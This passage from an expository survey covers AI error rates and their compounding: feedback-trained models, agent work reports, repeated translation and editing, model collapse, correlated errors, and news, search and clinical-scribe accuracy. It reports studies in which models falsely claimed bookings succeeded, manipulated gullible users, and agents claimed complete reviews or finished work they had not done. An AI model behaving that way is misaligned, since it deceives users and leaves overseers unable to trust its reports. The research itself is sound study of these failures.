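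Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error. After training, Llama-3-8B often reported that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. A user would normally discover the missing booking at the airport or earlier, but only after the thumbs-up had entered the training data.

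In another setting, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two of these users on average, and none about 13 per cent of the time. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also often showed little change.

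Other language models played the users, and each user's background text contained hints about how gullible that person was. Such hints are probably fainter in real conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their feedback is unrealistic for most people, and their experiment can't measure how much harm such training would do to the public. But their concern has some real-world support, since OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users in April 2025.

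### What recent models report about their own work

The models that Wen, Liang, Williams and their colleagues trained had at most eight billion parameters, and all are now old. Outsiders can rarely get earlier copies of the strongest commercial models, so they would find it hard to repeat the before-and-after comparison on those models. Researchers can still compare what a finished system reports with what it did. This comparison matters more now that AI agents carry out long tasks that nobody watches, because a person may read only the closing report.

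Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, on file-review tasks such as a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether software was ready for release. All the files in a task fitted within the amount of text the models could handle at once. The researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review, then compared the report with a log of its actions. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found in no other file.

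By that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6 per cent it admitted it. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for one version of GPT-5.6. Within the same family, more capable models were no more candid about the files they had left unread.

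The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their readers at least knew to look further.

These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying these rates to all work by agents. Another AI model classified the reports. It saw only each report and a list, computed from the log, of the files the agent had and hadn't opened.

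In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between software developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. Some were trivial, as when an agent added four items to a list of six tasks and reported that there were now fourteen. Others could have done more harm. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong repository. The tests had passed, which made the report more convincing.

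In a separate set of 286 cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem, the agent spent a median of under six minutes on it afterwards, which is short enough to fit the definition of a minor error. The mean was nearly 13 minutes because a few cases took far longer. Somebody noticed the problem in every case, so this set can't show what happened to claims that nobody challenged, or any harm those claims caused months later.

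Developers know about the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards, and it acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

Neither study of agents shows that training on approval caused the false reports. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations. Graders may have rewarded reports that looked complete, as OpenAI concluded about false claims by its earlier model o3. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always did the work and therefore couldn't learn from training the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. The second explanation doesn't require any grader to have been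 fooled. Researchers would have to vary the training and measure the reports again to tell the two explanations apart.

### How much better checking recovers

People catch many more errors when they check carefully. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in nearly five times as many ordinary outputs as their hired raters did, and in eleven times as many assertive ones. QuALITY itself relies on careful reading, since several people without a time limit could agree on the right answers. So someone with more time can often catch errors that fool a rater who has three minutes.

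Extra time doesn't always help people catch errors, as Casper and colleagues' example of people checking summaries showed. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for their reading task, one of which was trained on judgments that people made without a time limit. Training a model against that one still increased people's acceptance of wrong answers by 24 points. The reward model may have predicted those people's judgments badly, or the trained model may have found arguments unlike any they had seen.

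Sharma and colleagues estimated how much a perfect grader would reduce sycophancy. For each of the hardest misconceptions, a model instructed to agree with the user produced 4,096 answers, and a grader chose the best one. With the Claude 2 reward model as the grader, about 75 per cent of the chosen answers were sycophantic. With a perfect grader, which always preferred the truth, about 25 per cent were, presumably because some batches contained no truthful answer. Asking the Claude 2 reward model to favour truthful answers also helped somewhat.

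AI systems can also help people check answers by criticising them, writing tests, breaking a task into parts, or arguing against each other while a person judges. Wen and colleagues list these four approaches but note that, apart from one early study of AI critiques, researchers had rarely tried them on subtle, misleading errors. A method that helps people find ordinary mistakes may work less well on mistakes that remain after training on human approval. Sharma and colleagues' experiment still gives some hope, because the reward model that nearly always rejected a bare correction usually accepted one with an explanation.

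Automatic checks work well when there is a record to check against. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, and gave it a list of the ways agents' reports tend to go wrong. The detector checked each report against the log of the agent's work and found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims. The same model found 60 per cent when the researchers simply asked it to look for such claims. About 91 per cent of the claims the detector flagged were unfaithful, compared with 79 per cent for the simpler version.

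Those rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in the test, or a fifth, were unfaithful, and that the detector missed about 60 of them. The detector may have done better partly because the people who wrote its instructions also decided which claims were unfaithful. It also needs a log, which coding agents produce routinely but which doesn't exist for complaint letters that a department has failed to keep.

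The results of training for honesty are harder to interpret. After o3 made false claims, OpenAI trained it on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues later found misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of incomplete reviews by the three GPT-5.6 models. But these models might have done worse without such training, and admitting that a task is impossible is different from admitting to skipping part of a possible one. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into their own training, harmful behaviour fell only a little, although the model's scores on safety tests improved. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations worked better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation as a result.

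Another approach is to delay the rating until the rater knows the outcome. *RLHS* (2025), which shares some authors with *Machine Bullshit*, tested this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they scored the AI's advice. A customer who learns that a new television lacks a promised feature will probably not rate the assistant that promised it highly. In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, delayed ratings produced significantly more useful advice than immediate ratings did, and satisfaction stayed high.

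The approach suits a shop, where customers soon find out what they have bought. The researchers expect more trouble with long chains of events, where a simple simulation may not capture the causes. Rating the bus summary this way would require simulating what the council does with the 18 per cent figure over the next few years, and any mistake in the simulation would affect the rating.

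## Experiments on errors that pass from one output to the next

Most of those experiments looked at one output and one reader. In an office, people often use an AI summary to write another document, which someone may then ask a model to shorten, translate or update. AI text also ends up in the training data for new models. People who want a second opinion on an AI answer may well ask another AI. Researchers have tested whether errors grow along each of these three routes.

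### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested whether language models distort a text passed through them repeatedly, as players distort a whispered message in the game of telephone. They used models with seven to nine billion parameters and 150 short texts from each of three collections (news articles, book summaries and film scripts). A model translated each text from English into another language and back 100 times, with instructions to preserve all the original meaning. A stronger model then split each English version into single statements and calculated what share of them the original supported.

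One news story was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds of translation into Thai and back, there was only one slab and the car was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten rounds, a bus had been fined $50,000. After fifty, the bus was getting $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it, and there had been an explosion.

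On news articles, accuracy fell about five times as fast through Thai as through French, perhaps because the models had seen less Thai in training. In the hardest versions, each round passed the text through two or four languages, using a randomly chosen model for each step. The original supported only 5 to 8 per cent of the statements after ten rounds and about 4 per cent after 100, so nearly all the loss of accuracy came in the first ten.

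Adding a second model didn't reliably help. Two models taking turns translating through French did worse than either alone. Through Thai, they did better than the weaker model but worse than the stronger one. This makes sense because the second model never saw the original text, so it couldn't check the translation against it.

Stricter instructions slowed the loss, and so did a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy through French fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. These methods reduce new errors but don't correct existing ones, so a model that copies faithfully will also copy the invented 18 per cent in the bus summary.

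The models were small, and hardly any document is translated into Thai and back a hundred times, so the experiment is best read as a demonstration that small changes can add up to a different story when nobody checks the original.

### Twenty edits to a working document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested tasks closer to office work. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and wrote pairs of editing instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the final version with the original. They ran ten such pairs in a row, for a total of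 20 edits, with 19 models.

The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost an average of 25 per cent of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50 per cent, but 17 of the models handled Python code without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, kept at least 98 per cent of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

In individual runs, a model would get through most rounds almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair of edits. The scores fell smoothly only when averaged across runs, which made the damage look like the result of many small slips. Drops of at least 10 points caused about 80 per cent of the total damage. For the three best models, this means all the smaller slips together took off roughly 3 to 5 points out of 100 over 20 edits.

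This result counts against the idea that minor errors cause most of the harm, because an edit that ruins a tenth of a ledger isn't minor, even if nobody notices it. But Laban and colleagues also found that stronger models were better at delaying large failures and no better at avoiding small ones. If that continues, small errors will make up a larger share of those that remain. The strongest models' errors may also be harder to notice. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly replaced it with something wrong, which leaves the document looking complete.

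The damage kept growing, but at a slowing rate. GPT-5.4 lost about 21 points in the first ten edits and 8 in the next ten. In longer runs, its score had fallen below 60 after 100 edits and it was still losing content. This is much milder than the worst case from imitation learning, in which losses grow with the square of the number of steps. The damage was greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of about 10,000.

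The documents were real and the tasks plausible, but nobody looked at the results between edits. An accountant would probably compare the ledger's total before and after splitting it, and so catch many of the large failures. Giving the models basic tools, such as the ability to run code, lowered the scores by about 6 points, though the researchers say their set-up was not the best available. Models are improving quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. Developers have released stronger models since. The simplest protection is to keep the original and compare each new version with it, which is how the researchers found the damage.

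### Training new models on old models' text

In both of those experiments, the models stayed the same and only the text changed. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from training a new model on an old one's output, because training changes the model itself.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied this second process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each generation's training data, performance got only slightly worse.

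This process is called *model collapse*. Models lose rare material in the early stage. By the late stage, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

Rare material disappears first because a sample can easily miss it. Suppose one letter in 1,000 to the transport department is about wheelchair ramps. A sample of 1,000 letters has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A model that learned about letters only from a sample with none would not write about ramps, and neither would any model trained only on its letters. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that in simple models, the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text.

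*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared discarding old training data with keeping it. The researchers trained small models on simple children's stories. In one series, each new model learned only from its predecessor's stories. In the other, it learned from the original stories plus everything that earlier models had written. Errors rose in the first series but stayed level or fell in the second. The amount of data explained only part of the difference. When the researchers replaced the old stories with a larger set of new synthetic ones each time, the models still got worse, but more slowly.

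A simple mathematical model shows why the two designs differ. Each generation's data contains a fresh random error. If the new data replaces the old, that error goes into the next model in full, so after $n$ generations the squared error is $n$ times that of the first model. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is only $1/n$ of the total, so its error shifts the model by $1/n$ as much and adds $1/n^2$ as much to the squared error. The squared error relative to the first model's is then $1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots$, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

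| Generations | Squared error if new data replaces old | If a growing synthetic dataset replaces old | If all data accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

This ceiling applies to random errors but not to errors that lean one way. Suppose each model also shifts its output by one unit in the same direction, perhaps towards overconfidence. By the hundredth generation, the total shift is 99 units if new data replaces old and about 4.2 if data accumulates. With accumulation, the shift keeps growing, but it takes more than 12,000 generations to reach 9 units. If a tenth of each training set is real data and the rest comes from the latest model, the shift levels off at 9 units. Keeping the original data therefore greatly reduces the effect of a shared bias but does not remove it.

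### What counts as collapse

The replacement design is unrealistic because nobody discards all the existing data on the internet after training a model. Schaeffer, who also worked on the children's stories experiment, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Position*, a review of 28 papers on the subject. They found eight definitions of model collapse, which explains some of the disagreement. In one experiment with images, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it counted any increase as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence against collapse because the error had levelled off.

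Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at how long collapse would take. Even in one of the simple settings where collapse is certain, developers could train trillions of models on today's quantities of text before noticing anything. The researchers expect overall performance to hold up as long as training still includes real data. But they expect models to lose some rare material, and they don't know how much or how quickly.

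The dispute continued in 2026. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt a model's progress. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple setting, collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but finds that keeping even 1 per cent of real data changes the result.

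Some of these results are compatible. A model can stop improving as it gets more data without getting steadily worse, though the plateau is still a real drawback. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise reports that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. Researchers also broadly agree on the remedy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping real human data in the training set as standard practice, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) suggests that each generation may need some fresh data too.

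The more likely danger is therefore that models will lose rare material, which is easy to miss in an average score. A model could write excellent letters about a common topic such as late buses while having learned very little about a rarer one such as wheelchair ramps.

The laboratory loop also leaves out human selection. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that AI text persists in society only if a person or an institution keeps it. Editors improve the next model's data when they delete false sentences, but not when they make the hurried rater's mistake and keep whatever reads well. Real models also learn from text by many other models, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of this. Such training may lead different models to make the same mistakes.

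### When different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. The data were answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm with 71 models and HuggingFace with 349. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

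Models from the same company agreed more, by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on HuggingFace. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is worrying because an institution that wants a reliable second opinion will naturally choose another strong model.

Random guessing is a lenient baseline, however, because some questions have one tempting wrong answer that would catch people too. Others may have a mistake in the official answer, so that good models are marked wrong together when they are right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes in a set of estimation questions. Removing the 5.5 per cent of questions with suspect answers made little difference, and different models' errors still had a correlation of about 0.65 on the more robust measures. Errors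 were not clearly more alike among models from the same family.

Later studies also found that different models tend to make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the averaging formula, combining three forecasts reduces the typical random error by only 8 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 32 per cent if the correlation is 0.2.

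Errors that are correlated across models can still cancel over many different questions, since two models may both guess too high on one question and too low on the next. The danger is greater when many offices ask much the same question, because even ten different models may then all give the same wrong answer.

### Using one model to check another

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each and gets 100 wrong. A second model, equally accurate, answers the same questions as a check. If their errors were unrelated, the second model would be wrong on about 10 of those 100 and would give the same wrong answer on about three. Now suppose it is wrong on 50 of them and, as on Helm, gives the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases. The check is still worth having because it exposes 70 errors, but someone who looks only at disagreements will miss the other 30.

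Kim and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models.

Adding more models doesn't solve this. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the Colombian law questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 of the strongest models on other questions and found that every model was wrong on about 3 per cent of them, far more than one would expect from the correlations between pairs of models.

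A different model can still notice different things. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 52 per cent of the findings overlapped when the same model did both reviews, and 37 to 46 per cent when different models did. The study presents this as a description of the reviews, not a test of whether the models' errors correlate. Changing the form of the task may also help. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write software requirements in two formal languages. The rate at which two wrong versions matched fell from 25.2 to 21.9 per cent on one set of problems and from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent on another.

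Most studies of shared errors test models without giving them a document to consult, but an office often has one. A second model that reads the transport report can find that the 18 per cent figure isn't there, even if it would have invented the same figure itself. Yang and colleagues' detector worked well for a similar reason, because it had a log of what the agent had done. It is harder to check whether a summary describes the buses fairly, and two models trained on similar text may well give the same wrong answer.

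## Measured error rates of AI systems in public use

Researchers designed many of the tasks in those experiments to bring out errors, so the results are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer. Measuring that requires putting ordinary questions to the products people use and checking the answers. The most informative checks cover news, web search and doctors' notes.

### Answers about the news

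In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised the study with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

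Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added to its source. For each criterion they could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, and each journalist judged what counted as significant. They found a significant issue on at least one criterion in 45 per cent of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81 per cent.

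Significant problems with accuracy affected 20 per cent of answers, much lower than 45 per cent. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31 per cent, which included giving no source or citing a page that didn't contain the claim. Another 14 per cent figure covered answers that lacked important context. Gemini raised the total a great deal, with significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for the others. The four assistants were almost level on accuracy. Each question also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, an instruction that few users would type and that gave the assistants one more way to fail.

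Some of the errors were easy to spot. Three assistants named Francis as Pope more than a month after his death, and one of them gave the date of his death in the same answer. Other errors were closer to what Wachter and colleagues call careless speech. Gemini wrote that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the murder, but the police had begun while his appeal was still under way. Most readers would have no reason to doubt ChatGPT's account, but the BBC journalist who rated it thought it unfair enough to the police to bring a complaint.

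The broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers, so they have an interest in the result. They also didn't rate articles by human journalists on the same criteria, so the study can't show how much worse the assistants are than a newspaper.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its results from the two rounds can be roughly compared. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 per cent, which could be due to chance, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. Gemini and Copilot accounted for the improvement in accuracy. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds and got no more accurate. The first round used paid versions of some products and the second used only free ones, which may have hidden some progress.

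The EBU and BBC do not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. When the EBU raised the subject at a United Nations event that July, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

In May 2026, the start-up Forum AI tested newer systems by putting more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Straits Times reported in *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* that nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. According to Forum AI, the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors, as one would expect if training removes the mistakes that people can see. But the company used its own AI model to grade the answers, and Anthropic has asked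 to see the underlying data. Forum AI also found that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned to the political left, while Grok's leaned mostly to the right, so the biases would not fully cancel out for someone who consulted all four.

### Summaries in search results

Google puts an AI-written passage called an AI Overview above many of its search results. The start-up Oumi tested these overviews for the *New York Times* with 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the overviews gave the right answer 85 per cent of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91 per cent with Gemini 3.

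Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the text. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the results for 1,609 overviews by Gemini 3:

| Result | Share of overviews |
|---|---|
| Right answer, and the cited passages supported every claim | 39% |
| Right answer, but at least one claim without support | 52% |
| Wrong answer | 9% |

On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across the two models, wrong answers fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Between the same two models, right answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 per cent.

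An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi compared each overview only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, and the model may have drawn on other parts of those pages or on pages it didn't list. But Oumi checked only whether the overview answered the question correctly. If the question asked for a birthplace, an overview with the right birthplace and the wrong date of birth would count as correct, so the 9 per cent leaves out some errors.

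Other features of the test probably make the overviews look worse than they are in daily use. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions. Google objected that people don't search for such things and that some of the official answers are wrong. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points of the same result on Google's corrected version. That answers the objection about wrong answers, but the corrected version is a selection of the same questions, so it is no closer to what people search for. AI models also did most of the judging. Oumi checked samples by hand, but one of them had only 25 overviews. Oumi also sells tools for building models like the one that looked for unsupported claims.

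### Notes from the doctor's office

Neither of these tests measured how much harm an error might do, but doctors have tried to do so for AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The doctors assessed 356 of the drafts and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

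| Error in the draft | Share of drafts | Share of drafts where it rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted something the doctor would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Made something up | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Wrongly included or misattributed something from the visit | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no errors that the doctors noticed, and 5.3 per cent had at least one error rated 4 or 5. In one of these, the scribe added an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain, which was not what the doctor had proposed. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

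The doctors mostly judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. The figures don't include any errors that fooled the doctors, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

The scribe's vendor recorded how much the doctors edited 960 of the notes. The doctors typically changed 9 per cent of the words, and they left 14.9 per cent of the notes exactly as the scribe had written them. If doctors were as likely to leave a bad draft alone as a good one, about eight notes in 1,000 would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. Doctors probably notice many of the serious errors, which would lower that number. But it doesn't include serious errors, such as a wrong dose, that doctors may have missed in the notes they did edit.

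Other studies give rates that look much lower because they measure errors per sentence. Asgari and colleagues checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes under experimental conditions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they found made-up content in 1.47 per cent of the sentences, and that 44 per cent of it could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If these sentences were scattered at random, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one, and about a 12 per cent chance of containing one that could affect diagnosis or treatment.

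Comparisons of AI notes with notes written by people have had mixed results. In one, Ashok Reddy and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 people write notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and 30 raters scored the notes, as HealthDay reported in *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026). The AI notes scored lower in all five cases, by up to 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The raters didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each note, which makes this stronger evidence than most. But some of the recordings had background noise, accented speech or speakers in masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The people also worked from the recordings, whereas a busy doctor may write from memory between patients.

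*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* found physicians' notes only modestly better overall than AI notes. A review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which AI notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40, against 34.6 for clinicians' notes. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate, so a rater who cared mainly about presentation would choose the less accurate note. However, the study compared only 18 pairs of notes, and the accuracy difference of three points in total may not be meaningful.

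### How often people check

The doctors at Davis had a professional duty to read their notes, but most chatbot users have no such duty. Researchers also know less about what these users do with the answers they get.

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes a survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Across 27 countries and territories, 4 per cent of people said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. These are shares of all respondents, only about 10 per cent of whom used chatbots for news in a given week, so the 4 per cent could represent a large minority of those users.

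A British survey suggests a smaller difference. Press Gazette's *Google may buy publishers time* reports that 26 per cent of people said they would click on at least one news link in a ChatGPT answer, compared with 37 per cent for Google's AI Mode and 41 per cent for a Google search without an AI summary. Even before AI summaries, most people apparently didn't open a news link. The figures are people's predictions of their own behaviour, and they were collected for a publishers' association, which has an interest in clicks.

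Clicks on source links are an imperfect measure of how often people check answers. A person may open a link to read more about a subject without comparing it with the answer, or may check the answer in a textbook instead. In Oumi's test, a third of the claims had no support in the cited passages, so even a careful reader who followed the link would often be unable to tell whether the answer was right.

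Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 75 per cent of people who asked AI factual questions trusted the answers, according to another Reuters Institute survey, conducted in nine countries in August and September 2026. Only 21 per cent of respondents said they used AI because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64 per cent cited speed and ease. Such trust is reasonable if nine answers in ten are right, but it gives people little reason to look for the wrong one. Some people also use AI for checking, and 28 per cent of those who used it for news had asked it to evaluate a source, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026).

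### From a rate to a weekly count

Small error rates become very large numbers when a product has enough users. OpenAI gave its number of weekly users as 1.2 billion in September 2026. The other figures in this calculation are assumptions, chosen only to show how it works:

| Step | Assumption | Answers per week |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 10 per user | 12 billion |
| Answers to factual questions | A quarter of those | 3 billion |
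| Answers with a minor error | 5 per cent | 150 million |
| Errors the user doesn't notice | 80 per cent | 120 million |
| Errors the user acts on | 5 per cent | 6 million |

In the third row, an error rate of 1 per cent would give 30 million minor errors a week, and 10 per cent would give 300 million. Published estimates for Google vary for similar reasons. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, reports up to 225 billion false summaries a year. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so Oumi's 9 per cent error rate would give 450 billion if every search produced an overview. Chandler's figure is consistent with about half of searches producing one. Both figures apply an error rate from difficult quiz questions to all Google searches.

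Under these assumptions, 24 in 25 of the 150 million errors would not affect what anyone does. For example, someone might read that a film came out in 1994 instead of 1995 and forget it by the evening. Many of the remaining errors would have only trivial effects.

The count also leaves out what people would have read without AI. If the web pages they would have used were wrong 4 per cent of the time, they would have read 120 million errors a week anyway. AI would add 30 million, and by the same steps about 1.2 million of those would affect what someone does. If the pages were wrong 6 per cent of the time, AI would reduce the number of errors. Some people would not have looked anything up, and for them the comparison is between an answer that is usually right and no answer.

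Ordinary published text also contains minor errors. The Decoder gives Oumi's 37 and 56 per cent as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's account they are shares of all answers. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42 and 60 per cent. Webb identifies the AI model that judged correctness as GPT-5 in one part of the article and GPT-4 in another. Few readers would notice either error. People also leave things out in medicine, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omissions as particularly common in existing records.

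The same number of errors can cause very different amounts of harm. A million users who each got a wrong release date for a different film would do no damage, but giving a million voters the same wrong registration deadline could affect an election. The three assistants that named the wrong Pope show that products from different companies can make the same mistake at the same time. Neither the EBU study nor Oumi's test tracked whether anyone acted on an error or put it into a record. Lawyers who filed invented citations left evidence that they had relied on an error, but most users leave no such evidence.

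### Whether accuracy is improving faster than use is growing

ECO reports that in the six countries the Reuters Institute has surveyed since 2024, the share of people who use generative AI every week rose from 34 per cent in 2025 to 51 per cent in 2026, and daily use rose from 16 to 28 per cent. Simon reports that the share who had used it to get information in the past week also rose, from 24 to 38 per cent.

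Use rose from 24 to 38 per cent, so the error rate had to fall by about 37 per cent to keep the number of errors the same. Wrong answers in Google's overviews fell from 15 to 9 in every 100 between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, a drop of 40 per cent, which is about enough. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell by 27 per cent and the share with significant accuracy problems by 19 per cent, which is too little. The number of errors in news answers has probably grown, while the number in search summaries may have stayed about level.

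This comparison is rough because the surveys count people, who may each be asking more questions too, and because the BBC ran its tests before most of the growth that the surveys measured. The assistants of late 2026 run on much stronger models than those the BBC tested, and their answers about news may have improved a good deal. The studies of medical notes used different tools and scoring, so they can't show whether AI scribes have improved.

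In Oumi's test, the answers became more accurate, but the cited pages supported them less well. This resembles the case in which training leaves fewer errors but makes them harder to detect, although an unsupported claim isn't necessarily wrong and the comparison covered only 158 questions. If the pattern holds more widely, readers of AI summaries will see fewer wrong answers but have more trouble spotting those that remain.

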